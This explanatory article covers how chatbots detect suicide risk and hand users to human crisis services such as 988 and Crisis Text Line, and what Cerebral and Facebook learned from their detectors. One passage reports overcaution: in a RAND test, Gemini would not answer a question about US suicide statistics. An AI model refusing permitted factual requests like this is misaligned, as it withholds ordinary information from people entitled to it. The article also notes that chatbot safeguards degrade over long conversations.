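# Designing handoff from conversational AI to human crisis services

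## What a handoff to a crisis service involves

More than a million ChatGPT users a week discuss suicide or self-harm, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). A chatbot can reply at any hour, but it cannot provide the human connection that suicide prevention experts regard as critical. Designers therefore have to plan the handoff, which means any step that moves a person from a chatbot to human help. Handoffs range from a referral, in which the chatbot tells the person about a service and leaves them to contact it, to sending an ambulance or the police to the person.

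In a hypothetical case, a 24-year-old woman who has lost her job is using a general assistant at one in the morning to write to her landlord about late rent. After the third draft, she types that her parents would be better off without her and that she would like to go to sleep and not wake up.

Four things have to happen before that message leads to a conversation with a person. First, the system has to detect it. She has not used the word "suicide", so a keyword list would probably miss her message. A classifier, meaning a model that assigns a message or conversation to a category such as "possible suicide risk", has a better chance, particularly if it also uses her earlier messages about the job and the rent. Second, the system has to judge severity, because the same words could come from someone who is worn out or from someone who has decided to act tonight. Third, it has to choose a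 response. Fourth, she has to call or text a crisis line, or someone has to contact her, and a person has to answer. Even if the classifier works perfectly, she may not reach anyone if she never dials the number on the screen.

### Levels of suicidal ideation and the Columbia scale

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead without any intention of bringing death about. Active ideation ranges from thoughts of killing oneself to a plan with intent. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, stresses that people do not move along this range in order (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). Someone can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation, so a judgement that was right at first may be wrong half an hour later. The primer also lists implicit signals that are harder to detect than a plain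 statement. The woman's remark about her parents expresses one of them, the belief that one is a burden on others.

The best-known tool for structuring the judgement is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS. It consists of plain-language questions that anyone can ask, according to Columbia Psychiatry's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, so the interviewer need not be a clinician. The short screening version, Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), has six questions:

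1. Has the person wished to be dead, or to go to sleep and not wake up?
2. Have they had actual thoughts of killing themselves?
3. Have they thought about how they might do it?
4. Have they had some intention of acting on the thoughts?
5. Have they begun to work out the details, and did they intend to carry out the plan?
6. Have they ever done, started or prepared anything to end their life, and if so, was it in the past three months?

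The interviewer asks questions 3 to 5 only if the person answers yes to question 2. Everyone else goes straight to question 6, so someone with only a passive wish to be dead is asked three questions. The form ends with a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

The full scale has 18 items in four sections, according to *Instruments to assess suicide risk*. One section grades ideation from 1 to 5, in the same order as the first five screening questions. The others cover the intensity of the thoughts (how often they come, how long they last, and whether the person can control them), past behaviour, and the medical seriousness of any attempt. *Love and Suicide*, a study that used the scale, classes grade 1 as passive ideation and grades 2 to 5 as active.

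The woman's message amounts to a yes to question 1. It doesn't answer question 2, but a chatbot could ask her. *Staying safe from suicide*, NHS England's 2025 guidance for mental health practitioners, says that talking openly about suicide does not plant the idea and often brings relief. It also warns that people deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear, and that direct questions are never enough on their own. Question 6 is also hard for a chatbot to answer. Saltz and Leibowicz write that past attempts and past self-harm are the strongest predictors of later suicide, and that most AI systems have no access to that history.

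### Why nobody can reliably predict an individual's suicide

A severity rating describes how someone is now but is a poor predictor of what they will do. Machine learning algorithms predict about as poorly as older questionnaires. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and about 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. In the studies that followed groups of people over time, more than half of those who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm had been rated low risk by the algorithms. About 6% of the people the algorithms flagged as at high risk of suicide went on to die by it. The research is also weak, as Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

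Most of those algorithms used health records, often from patients who were already in psychiatric care. A chatbot company doesn't have those records, and its users are not a group already in psychiatric care. Spittal and colleagues calculate that in the general population, where about one person in ten thousand dies by suicide in a year, an algorithm this accurate would be correct for at most one in a thousand of the people it flagged.

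Questionnaires fail to predict suicide partly because it is rare and partly because suicidal intent can form too quickly for them to detect. NHS England notes that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and that many people who act on them had no plan or intention to do so even minutes earlier.

According to the guidance, seventeen people die by suicide in the UK each day. Five of them are in contact with mental health services, and clinicians had rated four of those five as being at low or no risk when they last saw them. These figures show that a low rating offers little assurance of safety. On their own, they don't show that the ratings are uninformative, because if clinicians rate nearly every patient as low risk, most deaths will fall in the low-risk group even when the ratings carry some information.

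England's guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), tells clinicians not to use scales, or the labels low, medium and high, to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment after self-harm. The Columbia form has labels of this kind at the bottom. NHS England extended the advice to all mental health practitioners. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, think the ban goes further than its evidence supports. The NICE review included two studies, neither of which tested whether using a tool changes patient outcomes, and NHS England widened the rule without a fresh review. Fazel helped to develop prediction tools of this kind, so he has a stake in the matter. He and Seyedsalehi still say that nobody should bring a tool into practice before validating it and measuring its effects.

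Whichever side of the dispute is right, a chatbot company would have poor grounds for withholding a route to human help from the woman because a model had scored her as low risk. The company still needs some form of triage, ranking people by urgency so that those at greatest risk get an answer first, because counsellors are scarce and no company could send an ambulance to everyone who sounds hopeless.

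### False positives and false negatives

Detection is a more modest task than prediction because the system only has to recognise that someone is having suicidal thoughts now. Flagging that person is correct even if they never act on those thoughts.

A false positive is a flag on someone who is not suicidal, such as a student who wants a statistic for an essay and gets a crisis message. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a similar case from a test by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which Google's Gemini would not directly answer a question about how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. A false negative is a failure to flag someone who is suicidal, as would happen if the assistant treated the woman's message as tiredness and went back to the letter.

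A company can usually reduce false positives only by accepting more false negatives, and vice versa. How many false positives it can tolerate depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. Seeing a crisis line number they don't need is a small nuisance for most people, but an unnecessary police visit can do real harm. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for more intrusive responses instead of using a single threshold for all of them.

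### Six responses, from least to most intrusive

| Response | What the company needs | What it can cost the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep talking | A model that stays safe through a long conversation | Delay, if the chat takes the place of human help |
| Show a hotline card | A detector and a correct list of crisis lines for each country | Little privacy, but all the effort of making contact |
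| Offer to connect | An arrangement with a service that can take the call or chat | Some anonymity, and the strain of facing a stranger |
| Notify a third party | Contact details, a basis in consent or parental authority, a rule for when to send | Control over who in their life knows |
| Alert a human reviewer | Trained staff at all hours, with access to the conversation | The privacy of what they wrote |
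| Send emergency services | A location, and staff able to judge that danger is immediate | Possibly their liberty, and their trust in the service |

The order is approximate, since some people would much rather have a stranger read their messages than have a parent find out. A company may also want to combine responses, for example by having a reviewer read a conversation before it alerts anyone else.

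Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that cuts off a person in crisis in effect abandons them, and that this may itself be a harm. But keeping the conversation open also has a risk. OpenAI has found that its safeguards degrade over long conversations, in which signs of risk may emerge gradually. The chatbot may be least dependable with the people who most need it to stay with them.

A hotline card is the panel with crisis-line numbers that an app shows when it detects risk. It is easy to add and barely interrupts the user, which is presumably why it is so common. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that crisis lines reduce immediate risk for people who call. But few people use a number that appears without context. The woman would have to leave the chat, decide to call and start over with someone who knows nothing about her.

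A warm handoff removes most of that work because the first helper makes the connection and stays until the next one has taken over. In American crisis care, both helpers are people. SAMHSA's *Evidence-Based Practices in Crisis Care* (2025), a set of training slides from the US federal agency for mental health and substance use, includes examples of a crisis-line counsellor handing a caller to a mobile team and a mobile team handing the person to a crisis facility. For the woman, a warm handoff might mean that the chatbot asks her permission, gives a counsellor a short account of what she has written and stays in the chat until the counsellor has replied. A button that dials the crisis line is a cold handoff, because nobody introduces her and nothing checks that anyone picked up.

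Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The study took place in a children's clinic with mental health services on the same site, which is very different from an online chat at night. Whether software can take the first helper's role is an open question. Participants at a Partnership on AI workshop in March 2026 called the warm handoff a core design problem that remains largely unsolved.

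Third-party notification is an alert to a parent, guardian or chosen contact of the person at risk. For adults, it depends on setup in advance. OpenAI introduced an optional Trusted Contact feature in May 2026, but NPR found that it can alert someone only if the user has already named them in the settings. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others, and she doubted that a bot could help them get past that barrier. The woman in the example thinks her parents would be better off without her, so she is unlikely to have named them as contacts that night.

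Escalation means passing a conversation to a more serious level of response, and alerting a human reviewer is one form of it. A reviewer may notice that a classifier has mistaken irony or a quotation for a confession, but review takes time and achieves little unless the reviewer can act. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases from a chatbot to the police or directly to human support, although some companies sent imminent threats to review teams.

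Active rescue means sending emergency services to a person, sometimes without their consent. The case for it is simple when someone is about to die, and NHS England tells practitioners that an immediate risk to life overrides confidentiality. The case against it is largely that the prospect of it deters other people from disclosing suicidal feelings or seeking help. The same NHS England guidance notes that fear of hospital often stops patients from disclosing these feelings, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold. Members of minorities at higher risk of police violence have a further reason to stay silent. Without a disclosure, none of the other steps can begin. A chatbot known for calling the police might save some users but deter many others from disclosing, though nobody has measured this tradeoff for chatbots.

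### Where people disclose, and when

The kind of product affects every step. With general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a suicidal message arrives among requests for recipes and computer code, from a user the company may know very little about. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer an ongoing personal relationship with a chatbot. They may hold months of intimate conversation, and a handoff sends the user away from the relationship the company is selling. Wellness apps such as Wysa offer a chatbot for mental wellbeing, usually outside medical regulation. Their makers can expect distress and plan for it, but Saltz and Leibowicz observe that general assistants remain the most widely used, so many people in crisis use them as a therapist by default.

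In the interviews for *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders described turning to chatbots late at night, when clinics are shut, at the onset of panic, and while waiting for treatment, which for one of them had taken four months. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. These respondents turned to it because they could not get professional help or because they feared burdening other people. They were recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, so they may be readier than most to seek help. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* reports that companies also face the difficulty that some users do not want a handoff and prefer to talk to the AI.

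*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) reports that participants who scored 10 or more on the PHQ, a standard questionnaire for depression symptoms, brought more mental-health concerns to ChatGPT than other participants did, and more often at night. ChatGPT offered more support in these contexts, but the researchers found no robust increase in how often it directed people to professionals.

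## How 988 and Crisis Text Line rank and escalate contacts

In the United States, a hotline card usually shows 988, the number of the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Some cards also list Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. 988 connects people based on their location, and the counsellor then finds out how much danger they are in. Crisis Text Line runs an algorithm on each texter's first messages and moves those who seem to be in the most danger to the front of the queue before a counsellor replies.

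### A call to 988

988 is a network of more than 200 independent crisis centres. The federal agency SAMHSA oversees it, and the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, describes how a contact moves through the network.

If the woman in the earlier example closes her chatbot and dials 988, she first hears a menu that offers a veterans' line, a Spanish-language service and local support. Another option, for LGBTQ+ young people, received almost 70,000 contacts in June 2025, the month before the government closed it. It was running again by October 2026, according to Gebbia's (2026) *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support*.

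If she chooses local support, the system sends her call to a centre near her approximate location. Until September 2024 it routed calls by phone number, so someone who had moved across the country and kept their old number could reach counsellors who knew nothing about services nearby. It still routes texts by area code, while chats on the 988 website are routed by the zip code the person enters. If the local centre doesn't answer a call within about two minutes, or a text or chat within about five, the system passes it to a national backup centre. Counsellors there can talk to her but know less about her local clinics and mobile crisis teams.

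A 988 caller would probably not wait long. From July 2022 to September 2025, the average time to answer a call stayed between 31 and 39 seconds. The full wait is a little longer because timing starts only after the caller has chosen from the menu, as SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* (2026) explains.

Ranking by risk begins when a counsellor answers, not during the routing that GAO describes. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor carries out a safety assessment. The *988 policies and procedures* of Mental Health Minnesota, one centre in the network, list four parts to this assessment: desire, intent, capability and buffers (whatever holds the person back, such as a child or a plan for next week). If the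 person has done something to harm themselves that day, the counsellor first finds out whether a suicide attempt is in progress.

The woman wishes to be dead but, as far as anyone knows, has no plan. Her call would most likely end with a safety plan, which is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps that make her surroundings safer. Mental Health Minnesota tells its counsellors to develop one before they call in any other service. Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, write that little is known about the quality of care on 988 lines, particularly the use of evidence-based practices such as safety planning. SAMHSA's quality plan for the network sets requirements for follow-up, in which a counsellor contacts the person again.

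### Imminent risk and active rescue

Counsellors follow a different procedure when they judge that someone is at imminent risk, meaning that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon without intervention. They first try to get the person to help keep themselves safe. They then try the least invasive intervention that would work, such as having a friend drive the person to hospital or sending a mobile crisis team. They ask for emergency services only if the person remains unwilling or unable to act, or if an attempt is already in progress. In those cases the policy requires them to do so, with or without the person's consent.

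A supervisor must be available for advice at all hours and must review every such request afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. The centre must confirm that the responders reached the person, or document its efforts if it can't. Chatbot companies could usefully adopt this confirmation rule.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from Vibrant, compiles the network's own figures on how often counsellors send emergency services. At the local centres that reported data for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023, counsellors did so on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%. The person agreed in 16,779 of those cases and did not in 16,402, which is 0.8% of all calls. In the other 5,578, about one dispatch in seven, responders could not find the person. A chatbot company that wanted to send help would face the same difficulty, often with less information than a phone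 number.

The 2% figure should reassure most callers, but it doesn't apply to someone close to attempting suicide. The same centres classed 66,209 calls as imminent risk, and the number of involuntary dispatches was about a quarter of that. Drapeau warns that the two counts may not overlap fully, because centres report them separately. Reporting was also patchy, and only 20 local centres were still sending data by the end of the period. Centres also differ in how often they send emergency services. In 2007, the rate at four centres ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of calls.

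In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that contacting 988 would bring law enforcement, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report from Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline for transgender people, argues that 988 has made non-consensual intervention systematic and calls for an end to it. The 988 network dropped the term "active rescue" when it rewrote its policy at the end of 2022, but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the new policy was "not that different" in practice.

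988 Lifeline (2024) says its primary mission is to prevent suicide among the people who use it. It expects counsellors to contact the police or an ambulance only when harm is imminent or under way and they cannot agree on a less invasive plan with the person. Drapeau describes a study from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers listened in on calls to crisis centres, including 33 from people whose suicide attempts were in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in six of those cases and did not start a rescue in ten. The network wrote its guidelines on imminent risk in response to failures like these.

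The figures don't settle the dispute because they measure how often responders went out but not whether the person was better off afterwards, and they omit people who never called because they feared the police. The critics have a strong case that 988 should tell callers plainly when it will act without consent. The case for abolishing involuntary dispatch altogether is weaker, because abolition would also apply to someone who has already begun an attempt and can no longer consent.

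### A text to Crisis Text Line

At Crisis Text Line, the number of texters at imminent risk peaks between midnight and 4 a.m., when the woman would be writing. Her first few messages would place her in a queue. In the charity's early days, counsellors had to read the whole queue and decide by instinct whom to take first, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*.

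Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, a blog post from July 2017, describes the attempts to automate that choice. The first used a list of 50 words that staff thought likely to indicate high risk. Texters who used any of them in their opening messages went to the top of the queue. The list produced false positives, such as people who wrote that they were not suicidal, only depressed, and it missed people who described what they were about to do without using a listed word.

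Staff then replaced the list with a statistical model based on pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a phrase *w* and the outcome "high risk", *h*, the formula is:

PMI(*w*, *h*) = log₂ [ P(*w*, *h*) / (P(*w*) × P(*h*)) ]

Suppose 2% of all conversations are high risk, but 8% of those containing a certain phrase are. The ratio is 4, so the score is 2, and the phrase counts as evidence of danger. A phrase that is equally common in high-risk and other conversations scores zero. Staff calculated the associations from past conversations, using the ratings counsellors entered at the end of each one.

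Experience Magazine reports that certain everyday nouns were four times more likely than the word "suicide" to indicate high risk, and that a crying-face emoji appeared four times as often as "suicide" in conversations that led to an active rescue. The emoji finding is weaker evidence, because people may also use that emoji often in ordinary sad conversations. A sign is useful for ranking to the extent that it is more common in dangerous conversations than in others.

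On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model was 90.2% accurate. It produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate. But accuracy is a poor measure for something rare. If 5% of texters were at high risk, a model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate. The other two figures only compare the model with a crude list, and the post doesn't give the model's sensitivity or positive predictive value.

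Crisis Text Line later moved to neural networks. Its post *Detecting Crisis* reports that the newer model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations, missing about one in seven. The post gives no figure for false positives. It says the charity was positioned to reach 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. *Data Philosophy*, the charity's description of its own methods, reports that high-risk texters waited 39 seconds on average during a US presidential election, when volume was eight times normal. All these numbers come from the charity itself and are several years old.

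The model was trained on counsellors' ratings rather than on later suicide attempts or deaths, so it estimates what a counsellor will conclude after talking to the person. That is sufficient for ordering a queue. Its errors also have fairly limited consequences. A texter it misses still reaches a counsellor, only later, and wrongly flagging a texter makes others wait a few minutes longer. If a chatbot's detector misses someone, however, that person may never see a crisis line's number.

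The woman's messages would probably not go to the top of the queue, since she has mentioned no plan. Because she has expressed suicidal thoughts, the volunteer who replies would ask whether she has a plan, the means and a time in mind. Crisis Text Line considers someone at imminent risk if they have suicidal thoughts, a plan and the means, and intend to act within 24 hours. Paid supervisors monitor the volunteers' conversations and decide whether to call emergency services. As at 988, that decision comes after attempts to agree on a safety plan.

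Crisis Text Line describes a case from a busy evening in December 2017 in which every stage worked. A texter's opening message indicated that an attempt was already under way. The algorithm moved the message to the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the person within an hour. The charity chose this example to promote its system, so it shows the system's best performance rather than its usual performance.

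### The dispute over Loris

Crisis Text Line's worst controversy was over the same archive of conversations that made the ranking possible. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared anonymised conversation data with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had spun off and partly owned. Loris used what it learned to make software for customer service staff.

Crisis Text Line said it had removed identifying details and that texters had accepted terms of service disclosing the sharing. Critics replied that a person in crisis is in no state to study terms of service, and that anonymised conversations can sometimes be traced to the people who wrote them. Three days after the report, the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. The researcher danah boyd, a board member, wrote publicly that she had been wrong to support the arrangement.

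People objected to old conversations being used commercially in a way texters could not have expected, while few objected to using them to answer the next texter faster. Chatbot companies that pass conversations to a crisis service, and the services that receive them, will face the same question of consent.

### Whether the conversation helps

Most of the evidence on outcomes comes from Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and her colleagues, who compare how people feel at the start and end of a contact. For *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007), counsellors at eight centres assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during the call. Suicidality fell significantly by the end. When the researchers reached 380 of the callers in the following weeks, their hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall.

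Surveys of people who used text or chat show more mixed results. In *Crisis Text Line Interventions* (2022), almost 90% of suicidal texters found the conversation helpful, but only about half said they were less suicidal by the end. In a 2021 study of the national line's web chat by the same group, about two-thirds of suicidal chatters found it helpful and just under half felt less suicidal. In interviews for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, people who had texted such services several times called them "hit or miss".

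Follow-up calls also look promising, based on similar evidence. In a study published in 2018, Gould and colleagues interviewed 550 people who had received them from six centres. Almost 80% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves.

None of these studies had a control group of similar people who did not make contact. People often call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. Those who had a bad experience may also be less willing to answer a survey. Gould's group came closest to a controlled test in 2013, using the staggered, randomised introduction of a training course across 17 centres. Callers who spoke to counsellors who had taken the course were more likely to end the call feeling less suicidal and more hopeful. This is good evidence that the counsellor's skill matters, but it doesn't show how callers would have fared without a call.

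The newest evidence is a study of suicide deaths that Vishal Patel and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. They projected how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide after July 2022 if earlier trends had continued. They expected 39,901 deaths and counted 35,529, or 11% fewer, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). Deaths fell by 18.2% in the ten states where 988 calls had grown most and by 10.6% in the ten where they had grown least. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom, the study's comparison country, had no similar fall.

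This is encouraging but doesn't prove that 988 calls caused the decline. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer of Syracuse University points out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states where more people call 988 may also be spending more on suicide prevention in general. If the state and national figures measure the decline the same way, the roughly 30 states with middling growth in calls must have seen a smaller decline than the states with the least growth, which would be surprising if calls were causing the decline. The researchers also turned to the younger group after finding only a slight effect across all ages.

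KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that total US suicide deaths fell from 2022 to 2024 and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025, while contacts to 988 kept growing. A rise that small doesn't refute the JAMA study, but it is a reason not to credit 988 with all of the earlier fall.

### What chatbot referrals could do to waiting times

Demand is growing without any help from chatbots. As of March 2026, 988's volume was 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). GAO's figures show that the network handles calls more steadily than texts and chats:

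| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Growth since July 2022 | 87% | 260% | 23% |
| Share answered locally, September 2025 | 83% | 43% | 39% |
| Answer rate, July 2022 to September 2025 | Rose from 83% to 90% | 82% to 100% | 70% to 99% |
| Average wait by month, same period | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

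In September 2025, the answer rate for calls ranged from about 57% in one state to 100% in another, a range that national averages don't show. Some contacts go unanswered because people change their minds and hang up, not because the service failed.

Text and chat services are easily strained because each conversation occupies a counsellor for longer than a call does, and because some states don't staff these channels around the clock. When volume jumped in June and July 2024, waits lengthened and answer rates dropped. In 2020, before the switch to 988 and the federal money that came with it, the line answered only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts.

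988 received about 157,000 contacts a week in September 2025. By a rough calculation, referrals from ChatGPT might add 20,000 a week, an increase of about 13%, or nearly a year's growth at the recent rate. A million or more ChatGPT users discuss suicide or self-harm each week. The calculation assumes that a fifth of them are in the United States and that one in ten of those contacts 988 because of a referral. Both fractions are guesses. If all the extra contacts were texts and chats, which is plausible for people who were already typing, volume on those channels would rise by about 40%.

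Many of these would be people 988 should be reaching. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use it. When Ueda-Ballmer surveyed adults under 50 about where they might look for mental health support, far more named generative AI than 988. Better referrals would therefore do some good even if they made the queue longer.

But centres can't expand quickly. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed had trouble recruiting and keeping staff, which they attributed to the stress, pay and hours. Funding is also uncertain. By October 2025, only 12 states and one territory had passed laws to fund 988 through a telephone fee, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*.

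A surge would also affect the two services differently. Crisis Text Line can still answer its highest-ranked texters quickly, but everyone else would wait longer. At 988, a person in immediate danger could wait behind people who are lonely, because nobody knows who is in danger until a counsellor asks. A chatbot could in principle pass that information to 988 if the person consented. 988 would need a way to receive it and evidence that the chatbot's risk assessments were accurate enough to use in deciding who waits.

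## Cerebral and Facebook: flagging messages for human responders

Software was already flagging messages from people in danger to human staff before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Facebook began flagging users' posts in 2017, and Cerebral, an American online mental health care company, flagged patients' chat messages in October 2022. Their methods are now dated, and neither system handled conversations with a chatbot. But Cerebral measured its detector's accuracy and speed in daily use, and Facebook called emergency services for people who had never signed up for care.

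### Cerebral's crisis-message detector

Cerebral's patients used a web and mobile app to write to their care team about appointments, medication and, in fewer than 1% of messages, a crisis. Staff took more than nine hours on average to respond to chat messages. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector that the company built to shorten this delay. Crisis Message Detector-1 (CMD-1) screened messages for suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence, and self-harm without suicidal intent. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" also counted as crises.

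The team had trouble finding enough examples of crises to train the model on. Of 596 messages drawn at random from those containing a crisis-related phrase, only 17 were crises. The team therefore used a log of known crises and labelled messages the patients had sent in the seven days before each one. This added 606 messages, 365 of them crises. About a third of the combined 1,202 messages were crises. The team used 721 messages for training and 481 for testing.

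CMD-1 first filtered out messages that contained none of 275 words and phrases, such as "feel terrible" and "hopelessness". A logistic regression model then scored the rest by adding up a weight for each word or short phrase and converting the total into a probability that the message was a crisis. Every ten minutes, a script posted the high-scoring messages to a channel in Slack, a workplace messaging app, with a link to the patient's medical record. A crisis specialist read each one and pressed a button to mark the flag as appropriate or inappropriate. Staff still read the other messages in the usual, slower way.

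In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, of which 0.55% were crisis messages. CMD-1 had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a positive predictive value of 66%, so about two in three flags were correct. Its reported specificity of 97% covers only the 9,795 messages that passed the filter. Over all messages, daily specificity ranged from 99.4% to 99.9%. This meant roughly nine false flags a day, which a small team can easily read.

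The sensitivity figure is less reliable. Cerebral counted a miss only if another member of staff later noticed the message and reported it to the specialists. Company policy required staff to report these messages, but if nobody noticed a crisis, the study counted the message as correctly left unflagged. The paper's counts also conflict. Its analysis of failures lists 17 misses, four of which the filter had discarded, while a table shows that the filter discarded 28 crisis messages. If the table is right, sensitivity was about 93%. The filter failed to recognise phrases including "tired of being alive" and "not exist", which are close to what the woman in the earlier example typed.

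Searching for misses directly is more reliable than waiting for staff to report them. *Beyond Simulations*, an audit of 20,000 sessions with the mental health chatbot Ash, used a second AI model to look for sessions that the app's safety classifier had missed. Clinicians confirmed 80 misses, although the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway in 77 of them. The count is a minimum because the clinicians reviewed only the sessions that the second model had flagged.

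CMD-1 had done much worse in its first test. On the 481 messages held out from training, its specificity was 12%, so it flagged nearly nine in ten of the harmless messages. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that the harmless messages in that test were unusually hard to classify because they came from patients who were about to have a crisis. But by their counts, about 70% of the harmless messages they labelled came from the random sample, so this can't be the whole explanation. A company that judged CMD-1 by either test alone would have badly misjudged how it would do on the other.

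After the launch, the median time from a patient's message to a specialist's verdict was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Almost all of that was the wait for the script, since specialists took a minute or less. These times are only roughly comparable with the earlier nine hours. The older figure is an average, which a few very long waits can inflate, and it covers chat messages in general. The newer one measures the time until a specialist has read the flag, which may be some time before anyone speaks to the patient. Specialists almost certainly saw crisis messages hours sooner than before, but the study didn't measure whether patients came to less harm.

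### Facebook's suicide-risk detection

Facebook users could already report a friend's post that worried them, but friends often reported suicidal posts too late or not at all. In March 2017 the company began using AI to look for such posts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Here's why Facebook's suicide screening tool is used in the US*. In November, Rosen (2017) announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that Facebook was extending the system to live videos and to other countries, though not to the EU.

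Facebook's engineers first tried keywords, which failed because people use the same words casually, such as when complaining about homework. They then trained a classifier on examples. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, recounts that early versions flagged too many harmless posts to be useful to reviewers. The engineers solved this by replacing the negative examples, which had been all other Facebook posts, with posts that people had reported as suicidal but reviewers had judged harmless. Many of these were complaints about homework, so the classifier learned not to flag them.

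Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) describes the finished classifier, which combined a score for the post with a score for its comments and added the time of day, the day of the week and the type of post. Comments like "Tell me where you are" tended to appear when someone was in imminent danger, and comments like "Call anytime" in less urgent cases. Facebook considered reports and comments from friends and family its strongest signal. A chatbot's detector has no equivalent signal because nobody else is reading the conversation.

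A trained reviewer looked at each flagged post. If the reviewer thought the person who wrote it was at risk, Facebook showed that person helpline numbers and a suggestion to contact a friend the next time they opened the site. If the danger seemed imminent, Facebook could ask local authorities to make a wellness check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. Software also ranked the reports, and Rosen wrote that those it marked as urgent reached the authorities twice as quickly as others.

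Facebook reported that its software led to more than 100 wellness checks in the month before Rosen's announcement and more than 1,000 by September 2018. That November, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people in a year. His count may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because it doesn't separate people the software found from people other users reported.

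None of them shows what happened next. A wellness check can find someone attempting suicide, or someone who was quoting a song. In 2018, nobody knew how often the checks ended in involuntary hospitalisation, according to an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. CBS News reported that John Torous, a psychiatrist, and Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, argued in a medical journal in 2019 that Facebook should meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent. They also noted that little was known about the reviewers' credentials, according to The London Economic.

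Mason Marks, a legal scholar, went further in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), warning that such systems could cause violent confrontations with police, needless confinement and even a rise in suicide risk. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), Marks concluded that Facebook should do less of this monitoring. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*, called it misguided and alarmist to regulate the algorithm like medicine. Toomey is right that a flawed system can be better than none, but whether this one was better depended on the outcomes of thousands of visits, which Facebook was far better placed than its critics to find out.

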